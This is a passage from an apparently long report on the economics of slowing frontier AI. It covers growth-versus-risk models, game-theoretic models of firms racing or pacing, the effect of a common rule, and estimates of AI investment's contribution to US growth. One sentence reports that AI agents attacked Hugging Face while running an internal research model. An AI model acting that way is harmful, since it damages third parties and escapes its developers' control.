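### Why faster growth can lower total risk

The models discussed so far treat a world without further AI progress as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop this assumption and conclude that faster technological progress often makes an eventual catastrophe less likely. They distinguish state risk from transition risk. Goff (2025) explains that state risk, such as the danger from existing nuclear weapons, accumulates for as long as society stays at a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established.

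Faster technological progress reduces state risk, which builds up for as long as society stays at a dangerous level of technology. Suppose the world faces a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until better technology removes the hazard. If that takes 100 years at the present pace, the total risk is about 18 per cent. At twice the pace, it takes 50 years and the total risk is under 10 per cent.

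Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. A richer society gains less from further consumption and has more to lose, so the risk of catastrophe may first rise as technology advances and then fall as spending on protection grows. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

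By contrast, doing a dangerous experiment sooner leaves total transition risk unchanged if the experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens. But a later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard increases more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. This could happen if developers in a hurry skipped tests or had no time to learn from one model before training the next.

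The safest pace of development depends on both kinds of risk. In a simple example, the yearly hazards at today's pace, added up over the whole period of development, are 0.20 from state risk and 0.05 from transition risk. If the yearly hazard of experimenting rises with the square of the pace, doubling the pace halves the total from state risk and doubles the total from transition risk. The combined total falls from 0.25 to 0.20, so going faster is safer. Doubling the pace again brings the combined total back to 0.25. If transition risk instead contributes 0.80 at today's pace, half speed is safest and lowers the combined total from 1.00 to 0.80.

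The abstract of the revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describes the safest growth rate as typically positive and possibly high. Below that rate, growth raises consumption and lowers total risk at the same time. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one against a short slowdown of frontier AI. The 2024 result concerns an acceleration of all technology together, whereas a limit on frontier models would leave most other research free to continue, including research on vaccines and other protection. (It would lose whatever help the delayed models might have given.)

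The state risk that builds up during a short delay also looks small. Growiec and Prettner estimate that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. Even if humanity could expect only a few thousand years, the risk of extinction would be a few hundredths of a per cent a year. A two-year delay would then add roughly a tenth of a percentage point or less, and a modest improvement in AI safety would outweigh that added risk.

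The philosopher David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* raises a further objection to the Kuznets curve. According to a forum *Summary* of the work, Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the curve makes risk depend on consumption, although the most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology. If so, the model gives no strong reason to expect greater wealth to reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves allow that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed is itself dangerous. Advocates of pacing believe both conditions hold for AI.

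### What firms and voters would choose

In these models, the high value of growth is not enough to justify advancing AI at full speed. The planner in Jones's model accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption, but rejects the same technology when the hazard doubles. The choice depends on the size of the risk and whether time reduces it, and people who value growth equally can disagree about both.

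But no firm receives all the benefits of AI and bears all the harm, as the planner does. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the new technology too early because they ignore the damage to others. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, if AI that spreads disinformation is profitable for a social media company, the company would be among the first to use it, even if the effect on democracy is disastrous. A firm that stops alone also gives up its gains while remaining exposed to the hazard its competitors create.

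The planner also has no debts. In these models, slower growth reduces consumption, but it never causes bankruptcies or unemployment, or leaves a developer unable to pay for computing capacity that it ordered years earlier. The models therefore leave out the losses most likely to make firms and governments abandon a slowdown.

Voters might not choose as the planner does either. An elderly voter has more to lose from a delay in medical progress than a young one, and future generations have no vote. Jones's formula also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich ones, because extra consumption is worth more to them. By the same logic, wealthy technology executives should be unusually cautious, but Growiec and Prettner suspect the opposite. They expect a few political leaders and chief executives to make the decision, and they think these people's public conduct suggests an exceptionally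 low aversion to existential risk.

Finally, the planner in these models can slow one technology without affecting anything else, while real rules often discourage work they were never meant to stop. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability law. A slowdown of frontier AI could likewise discourage harmless uses, which would add to its cost.

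## Models of firms racing for the same market

Unlike the planner in the growth models, real firms have rivals. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when firms that care only about profit would slow down on their own. Researchers solve its models for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could gain by changing only its own choice.

### A prize for arriving first

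Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that cuts safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to win with a disastrous AI. If nobody knows how capable any team is, these effects balance when

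*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*).

Here *n* is the number of teams and *e* is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If *μ* is still 1 but *e* is one half, two teams take no risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to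 do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Adding competitors does not always make such a race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them once it passes an unknown limit. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. A merger between developers could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which model describes the industry better.

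### When two firms would slow down together

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm decides once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a working paper that appeared twelve days after Amodei's essay, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Their model has four parts.

1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability *A* is the sum of its past speeds.
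2. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. It stands for the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle.
3. As long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, nobody is in danger. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face the same hazard, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
4. Firm *i*, with rival *j*, earns profit at the rate exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ). Its own progress at full speed makes its profit grow at rate *α*, and its rival's progress makes it shrink at the smaller rate *β*. When both race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*.

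Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant *λ*. If they pace, they move along the threshold at speed *g*, and their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) with no danger. A profit that grows at rate *k* for ever is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) times its present level to a firm that discounts the future at rate *r*. Pacing is therefore worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

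If both race, profits grow faster, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, because profits may end at any moment. Racing is worth

1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. After cancelling *r* from both sides, this gives

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace, and the hazard they avoid must be at least that large. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

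Fudenberg and Koh give an example that doesn't specify the length of its time unit. If the unit is ten years, a firm's own racing makes its profit grow at 20 per cent a year, its rival's racing reduces that growth by 10 percentage points, and the discount rate is 30 per cent a year. The safety threshold moves at half the racing speed, and the effective hazard is 9 per cent a year. If both firms pace, each gives up 5 percentage points of growth but avoids the hazard, so pacing is worth 4 years of current profit, compared with about 3.45 for racing.

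This comparison does not show that the firms would pace, because each firm chooses only for itself. Suppose one firm broke away while the other kept pacing forever. With a constant hazard of 9 per cent, its profit would grow at 15 per cent a year and breaking away would be worth 4.17 years of profit, more than the 4 it gets from pacing. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the rival's response prevents this, because a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. A firm that breaks away for good therefore faces a racing rival at once and gets only 3.45 years of profit.

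Slowing down alone can fail for the opposite reason. Suppose one firm is at the threshold with a lead of one year's work at full speed, and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down, the rival catches up after two years and the race resumes. Those two years are safe, but the leader loses its lead, and the result is worth 3.40 years of profit, slightly less than the 3.45 from racing straight away.

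There are therefore two limits on the hazard, and they divide the possible outcomes into three regions.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which of the two is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| From there to (1 − *g*)*α* | 5% to 10% a year | Both |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

The limits differ because a firm that slows alone loses 10 points of growth from its own progress and is still hurt by its rival's progress. When both slow, each still loses those 10 points but avoids 5 points of damage from the other's progress, so its net loss is 5 points. Between the limits, both firms would be better off if both slowed, but each will slow only if it expects the other to. A public agreement could matter a great deal there, even without penalties, by giving each firm a reason to expect the other to slow.

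Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If their models have already passed the threshold, they must pause until safety work catches up, and the hazard continues while they wait. In the example, two equally capable firms would wait at most about 15 months, a figure that comes from the example's numbers and is not an estimate for any real company. If safety work needed longer, both would earn more by racing. Advocates of pacing believe that capabilities are already ahead of safety, so the case in which firms have passed the threshold is probably the relevant one.

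The condition is much harder to meet for firms that expect rapid growth. If racing made profits grow at 50 per cent a year and pacing halved that, the hazard would have to be at least 25 per cent a year before a firm did better by pacing. A 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the top of the range that industry leaders have mentioned, is a hazard of only about 14 per cent a year even if spread over just two years, so firms with those beliefs and growth prospects would race. The model overstates the obstacle somewhat because it assumes that profits grow for ever, whereas a real developer that slows down may just reach the same market later.

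A firm's patience can also matter. If the hazard rises as capabilities move further ahead of safety, the greatest danger comes late in a race, and a firm that heavily discounts the future gives that danger little weight. A developer that needs new funding soon may act the same way even if its managers are patient.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the setup so far, each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag between developing an AI model internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps some of that lead afterwards.

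In the example with a constant hazard of 9 per cent a year, the two firms can sustain pacing if the lag is shorter than about six years. At 6 per cent, the lag must be no longer than about ten and a half months. Pacing is an equilibrium at any lag if the hazard is above 10 per cent, but no amount of openness makes it one if the hazard is below 5 per cent.

This is a good argument for the outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman have promised to admit, since evaluators who see internal AI models can shorten the lag. The argument holds only in the middle region, and only if the evaluators can tell rivals what they see. The racing model also assumes that internal AI models are harmless until they are deployed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July mostly ran an internal research model, so a secret race could endanger both firms sooner than the racing model predicts.

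Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, the opposite of Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when each team knows the other's capability, because a team that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, showing that teams compete more if they learn they are close but less if they learn they are far apart. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh comes mainly from timing. If firms choose only once, learning that a rival is close can only lead them to take more risks, but if they can respond later, they can also use what they learn to punish a rival that speeds up.

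### What a common rule would change

A common rule is a limit that binds every competing developer at once. It leaves their relative positions unchanged, and it gives each developer more safety in return for its own delay because the others delay too. Neither is true of a promise by one company, or of a rule that requires safety checks but lets each company choose its speed.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much such a rule would slow firms down. In the model, three firms choose what share of their compute to devote to capability research. They start when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and finish when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower firm knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. The firms compete for a commercial prize worth half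 of the industry's final value, and a one-year head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A catastrophe at any firm destroys the final value of all three.

A company will accept another month of delay only if it reduces danger enough. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards.

1. Under a common rule, delay costs the industry only the time value of money, 0.25 per cent a month. The three companies together want another month as long as it lowers cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points.
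2. A company deciding alone counts only its own third of the benefit that its delay brings to all three. It therefore requires a reduction three times as large, 0.75 points.
3. It also fears losing the prize. This adds another 7.5 points, so it requires a reduction of about 8.3 points for each month.

The required reduction is 33 times as large for a racing company as for the industry under a common rule, and the speeds differ accordingly.

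| | Compute spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Prize, but each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

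Racing carries a higher chance of catastrophe than the common rule because companies compete for a prize for speed and because they ignore part of the hazard they add. The share of the gap due to the prize depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If companies first count all the hazard they add, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average over both orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because a company that ignores two thirds of the harm is also three times as willing to take risks for the prize.

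One company's restraint achieves much less than the common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of compute, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under the common rule. The reduction is about 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. The other two companies continue their dangerous projects and now have a better chance at the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm, because rivals in their model slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step towards restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value, and by speeding up if it is small.

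A voluntary promise by all three companies to slow down would not hold in this model either, because each would gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word. A binding rule needs monitoring that can detect secret violations, since a small lead is no less valuable when the other companies comply equally. The rule must also limit speed itself. If every company has to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, racing companies raise their capability research to 75 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race.

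If companies published every research finding immediately, the effect would be the same as that of the common rule in Gan's model. No company could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of the progress it shared. Real companies would publish late or withhold some findings, which would restore part of the advantage of moving fast. Foreign rivals would also read the published findings.

These figures are calculated from assumptions rather than measured. Gan's paper is a preprint, circulated before peer review. Several of its central inputs, including the 18 months, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the number of companies, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing companies devote half their compute to capability research, and sets the strength of the contest at whatever value makes them choose that share.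 The large role of the contest is therefore partly a result of how its strength was set. If the danger is as great as the scenario supposes, the calculation can show that ordinary discounting and disregard for others' losses are too weak to explain why companies would devote that much compute to capability research.

With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 69 per cent of the gap when removed first, 20 per cent when removed second and 44 per cent on average. The calibration fails if that chance is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and disregard for others' losses are then enough to push companies past the assumed speed, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent, although these do not assume development at full speed. The calibration also fails if the race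 takes less than about 13 months, because each month is then so dangerous that finishing sooner can be attractive in itself, and no strength of contest makes 50 per cent speed the companies' best choice. If the strength of the contest stays at its original value, they race at the highest speed the model allows.

In this model, the common rule is in the companies' own interest because it makes each one much more likely to survive, which more than triples its expected final value compared with racing. But that calculation leaves out everything that happens before the finish, including sales to customers and payments for compute. A company whose investors expected the prize in 18 months would have to keep operating for 69 months under the common rule.

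It also assumes that owners discount the future by only 3 per cent a year, far less than the return investors in a risky young company normally require. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the first month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 1.7 points, which only just offsets a month's wait for owners who require a return of roughly 20 per cent a year. Those owners would agree on almost no slowdown, even if a common rule removed every competitive reason for speed. If they believed the chance was 75 per cent, they would still want the rule, because a month of delay would then lower the hazard by 8.3 points.

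### Whether a catastrophe would reach a firm's profits

In these models, profit-seeking firms slow down only because a catastrophe would end their profits. Some leaders of real AI companies have publicly acknowledged a danger of that kind. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

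Many lesser disasters would not end the developer's profits. Most of the damage from the botnet that Amodei fears would fall on other people, and the developer would pay for it only if courts or governments forced it to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. If only half of all catastrophes would end the firms' profits in Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard that matters to the firms falls from 9 to 4.5 per cent a year. That is below the 5 per cent needed for pacing to be an equilibrium, so racing becomes the only one. Managers who care about harm to others would be more willing to pace than this suggests.

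*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the risk of a catastrophe that would reach everyone may not restrain a firm, because the firm faces the same risk if its rival deploys first. Suppose the first AGI earns its maker $50 billion if it works and has a 30 per cent chance of ruining everyone. A firm that waits for its rival to deploy still faces the 30 per cent chance of ruin, and earns nothing if all goes well. Deploying first is therefore worth $35 billion more on average (70 per cent of $50 billion), no matter how bad the ruin would be.

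The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting leads the rival to wait too, it lowers the risk, and the size of the disaster again matters to the decision. Tan accepts, citing a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, that restraint can be stable before a race begins, but holds that it fails once the race is under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, firms can return to pacing after they have started to race, as long as they are not too far above the safety threshold. Restraint during a race depends mainly on whether each developer can still see its rival slow down and believe that it will continue.

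Investors may be harder to restrain than managers. None of these models measures what investors believe, and high share prices are weak evidence of it because they also reflect expected growth. Investors expect the dividend on the $200 share described earlier to grow by 5 per cent a year. If they came to believe that the company alone faced a 9 per cent yearly hazard, the share would fall to about $71. But if the hazard also threatened everything else they could own, they could not escape it by selling, and the share need not fall relative to other investments.

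An investor who fully believed in the danger could still finance a developer, for much the same reason that a firm joins a race it wishes were not happening, but the belief would change the investor's attitude to a rule that binds every developer. Someone who owns shares in several developers also has less to lose from such a rule than someone who has bet on one, because it matters little to them which developer wins.

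## How much economic growth comes from AI investment

According to the incompatibility argument, states, like firms, rely on the growth that AI spending brings. Published estimates of that spending's share of recent US growth range from zero to 92 per cent. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things, and they are much closer once those differences are taken into account.

### How national accounts record a data centre

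Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, and subtracting imports. They subtract imports because GDP measures only what a country produces, while the other items include goods made abroad. If an American shop pays $500 for a sofa from China and sells it for $1,000, American GDP rises by about $500. The economist Hannah Rubinton gives this example in The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

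Computer equipment makes up roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from Asia. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre and imports all the equipment, investment rises by $1 billion, imports rise by $750 million, and GDP rises by the difference, $250 million. The imported equipment does not change GDP, because the $750 million it adds to investment is subtracted again as imports. Economists often call such imports a drag on growth, but the term is misleading for this reason.

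*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes other ways that a data centre's services enter GDP once it is running. A household's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign firm's use of an American data centre counts as an export. Training a new model counts as investment in research and development if the developer records it that way. A limit on capability research could therefore lower measured investment even if nobody cancelled a data centre. When an American business buys AI for its own use, the purchase adds nothing to GDP directly, because it is a cost of producing something else.

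AI investment has to keep rising to keep contributing to growth, because growth depends on how much spending changes. If spending on the American-made part of data centres rises from $300 billion to $450 billion in a $30 trillion economy, that adds 0.5 percentage points to growth that year. If spending then stays at $450 billion, it adds nothing to growth the year after, even though just as much construction is under way.

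### Why the estimates disagree

The largest differences between estimates come from the treatment of imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated, without subtracting imports, that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. Without that investment, the economy would have grown at a rate of 0.1 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted imports and found that the same categories contributed almost 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.6 in the second. Growth averaged about 1.6 per cent a year over the two quarters, so their share was a little under 30 per cent.

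The size of the import adjustment varies greatly from quarter to quarter. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three economists at the US Federal Reserve, tracks it by counting software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade in computers. In the last quarter of 2025, these items contributed about 0.75 percentage points to growth before the adjustment and only 0.14 after it, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at a rate of 2.1 per cent, they contributed 0.73 points after the adjustment.

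Economists also disagree about which purchases count as AI investment. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, James Knightley of the bank ING estimates AI's share of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 in three ways. Information-processing equipment, software and data centre construction together account for 50 per cent of growth, but this includes photocopiers and medical instruments. A narrower measure based on computers and software gives 44 per cent, which falls to 36 per cent after subtracting net imports. Knightley then lowers this slightly, because some computers go to ordinary offices, and settles on about a third.

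Another adjustment subtracts the computers and software that firms would have bought without AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* finds that technology investment, including research and development, contributed an average of 0.4 points to annual growth between 2007 and 2019 and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. Only the increase of about 0.35 points can plausibly be due to AI, before subtracting imports. According to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*, the forecasting firm Capital Economics estimates that AI investment contributed roughly 0.3 points in 2025 and expects about the same for 2026. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) gives 0.4 points for 2025, through several channels.

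The higher estimates are harder to explain. Bloomberg Economics estimated around 1 point for the first half of 2025 even after allowing for imports, as Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported, which would be more than half of growth in that period. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated 0.97 points for the first three quarters of 2025, which CFO Dive compares with the 0.81 points that technology investment contributed in 2000, during the internet boom. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, put the contribution to recent growth at about 1.3 points in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) does not specify the period or whether imports were subtracted. But in the government's first estimate for early 2026, equipment contributed 0.8 points and software nearly 0.6 before imports were subtracted,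 according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew 2% in the first quarter, helped by AI boom* (2026). Slok's figure is close to that total, so it probably doesn't subtract imports either.

At the other extreme, economists at Goldman Sachs concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025. *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, from the investment research firm Morningstar, puts the contribution at 0.4 percentage points as officially measured, and at 0.6 after correcting for investment that the statistics miss. Carpinelli and colleagues suggest this could happen because statisticians may mistake some servers for everyday business costs and may miss part of the value that American chip designers create when factories in Asia make their chips.

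| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted? | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | No | 92% of growth |
| Bloomberg Economics, in Advisor Perspectives | First half of 2025 | AI-related capital spending | Yes | About 1 point |
| Economic Policy Institute | First half of 2025 | Technology investment above its earlier norm | No | About 0.35 points |
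| St. Louis Fed, in CFO Dive | First three quarters of 2025 | AI-related investment | Not stated | 0.97 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Yes | 0.2 to 0.6 points a quarter |
| Goldman Sachs, in The Spokesman-Review | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Capital Economics, in CBS News | 2025 | AI investment | Not stated | About 0.3 points |
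| Oxford Economics | 2025 | AI spending, several channels | Not stated | 0.4 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centres, power, computers | Yes | 0.73 points |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Yes | 36% of growth, trimmed to a third |
| Apollo, in EconoTimes | "Recent" growth | AI-related investment | Not stated | About 1.3 points |

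CBS News also attributes to Federal Reserve researchers an estimate that AI-related spending made up roughly 20 per cent of GDP over the preceding year. This cannot be right, because a fifth of American GDP is about $6 trillion and the largest data centre companies are on course to spend around $800 billion in 2026. The estimate is probably based on Soto and colleagues, who cover the same kinds of spending but measure contributions to GDP growth and don't give a figure of 20 per cent themselves. Twenty per cent is believable as a share of growth. Carpinelli and colleagues put the share at around 20 per cent for the first three quarters of 2025, though their quarterly figures imply something nearer 15.

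Estimates of AI investment's contribution to growth that subtract imports mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points, in an economy growing by 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. Data revisions alone can change these estimates noticeably. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* recorded Soto and colleagues' figure for early 2026 as 0.63 points, when official growth for the quarter was 1.6 per cent. The figure rose to 0.73 points with the later data.

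Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not measure how much growth the country would lose without AI. If data centres compete with other projects for electricians, power and credit, some of those projects would go ahead if AI spending fell. Knightley thinks that technology spending has "effectively cannibalised" other business investment, which fell year on year for six quarters in a row up to early 2026. The Economic Policy Institute blames the fall on tariffs, deportations and uncertain policy. If Knightley is right, the accounting figures overstate the country's dependence on AI, but on the Institute's account little other investment would replace AI spending.

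### Spending out of share wealth

AI also supports growth through the wealth effect, in which households change their spending when the value of what they own changes. Investors have bid up technology shares in the hope of profits from AI, and people who own those shares spend more.

The economist Menzie Chinn works through what would happen if this went into reverse in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), published on 6 November. He considers a fall of $3 trillion in the value of shares. From a study by Bigot and Espic he takes an estimate that households spend an extra 2.7 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. The calculation is then

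$3 trillion × 0.027 = $81 billion.

American households spend about $22 trillion a year, so this would lower consumption by about 0.37 per cent and GDP by about a quarter of one per cent. Consumption grew by 2.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the whole effect came in one year, consumption growth would slow to about 2.1 per cent.

The 2.7-cent estimate is uncertain. The Economic Policy Institute uses 2 cents, which would make the loss of spending $60 billion. Knightley assumes 1.5 cents, for a loss of $45 billion, because the richest fifth of households hold 72 per cent of the country's wealth and spend less than a cent of each extra dollar. The loss of wealth could also be much larger than $3 trillion. Households own about $40 trillion in shares, and the Institute calculates that a return to more normal prices relative to earnings would cost them about $10 trillion.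 At 2 cents per dollar, they would spend $200 billion less, or about 0.65 per cent of GDP.

Rising share prices, like rising investment, add to growth, and the boost ends if they merely stop rising. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that the wealth effect is adding roughly 0.5 percentage points to growth in 2026, and that a 20 per cent fall in the S&P 500 would make it subtract 0.5 points instead. In Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), Chinn calculated that GDP growth would be about two thirds of a point lower if household wealth only kept pace with inflation during 2026.

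On these figures, share wealth supports American growth about as much as data centre construction does, and the Economic Policy Institute thinks it supports growth more. However, Knightley's estimate of a wealth effect of 0.44 per cent of GDP is based on the entire $33 trillion increase in households' financial assets since the release of ChatGPT, some of which would surely have happened without AI.

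### What a retreat in investment would cost

Several forecasters expect AI investment to weaken even if no government slows it down. Capital Economics predicts that it will grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028. Brown argues that the present pace would make sense only if the major AI companies reached about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which he thinks very unlikely.

His colleague Vicky Redwood estimates that a 10 per cent fall in AI spending would take about 0.1 points off growth. This is reasonable, because 10 per cent of $800 billion is $80 billion, or about a quarter of one per cent of American GDP, and a good part of that money buys imports or pays for data centres in other countries. The economy would also lose the 0.3 points that rising investment contributes now, so growth would be about 0.4 points lower than today.

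According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), Capital Economics' chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates that a pullback in AI investment would reduce US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. The firm does not expect this to cause a recession as long as demand for AI services holds up. It argues that work would continue on data centres already under way, since they take years to build, and that technology companies have done little hiring that they would need to reverse.

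Chinn's analysis is similar but allows for more risk. Builders who lose their jobs spend less in local shops, so a fall in investment usually lowers GDP by more than the fall itself, an effect economists call the multiplier. Chinn reasons that if a fall in imports has a multiplier of about the same size, the two effects roughly cancel and the end of the boom does little direct harm to GDP. Most of the harm would then come from the wealth effect, though that would not be enough on its own to make growth negative. He adds that a disorderly fall in share prices would create uncertainty, which makes people and firms spend less, and he leaves the overall outcome open.

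A month later, the large banks forecast US growth of between 1.9 and 2.5 per cent for 2027, down from 2.6 per cent in 2026, according to the Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*. JPMorgan Chase forecasts "only a benign moderation in AI-related spending", although it worries about an economy that "flies on one engine". Bank of America warns that a true bust would probably hit shares, consumption and jobs together and raise the risk of a recession.

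Capital Economics' figures allow a rough estimate of that combination's effect. If AI spending fell by 10 per cent and the S&P 500 by 20 per cent in one year, investment would go from adding 0.3 points to growth to subtracting 0.1, and the wealth effect from adding 0.5 to subtracting 0.5. Together, these changes would lower growth by 1.4 points, from 2.6 per cent to about 1.2. The estimate leaves out multipliers, bankruptcies and panic, any of which would make the outcome worse, and interest rate cuts, which would soften it. The Economic Policy Institute likewise thinks that quickly losing both supports could bring the economy close to a recession. The United States would therefore lose much less from a gradual decline than from a sudden collapse.

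### Suppliers abroad

The imports that statisticians subtract from American GDP are other countries' exports, and they add to GDP in those countries. AI-related products made up 23 per cent of all American imports in 2025, up from 15 per cent in 2023, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis research cited by Axios. Their value grew by 73 per cent over the same period, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the same research.

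Shearing expects a pullback to hurt Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips that American firms design. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the working memory that AI chips need in large amounts. Both economies are far smaller than the American one, so a lost order of the same size is a much bigger share of their income. Mexico and Vietnam are also exposed because they supply many of the finished servers.

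The World Trade Organization found that AI-related goods accounted for nearly half of the growth in world goods trade in the first half of 2025, though they made up only about 15 per cent of that trade. The Federal Reserve (2026), which cites the finding, cautions that the WTO's definition of AI-related goods is broad and includes a lot of machinery for making chips of every kind.

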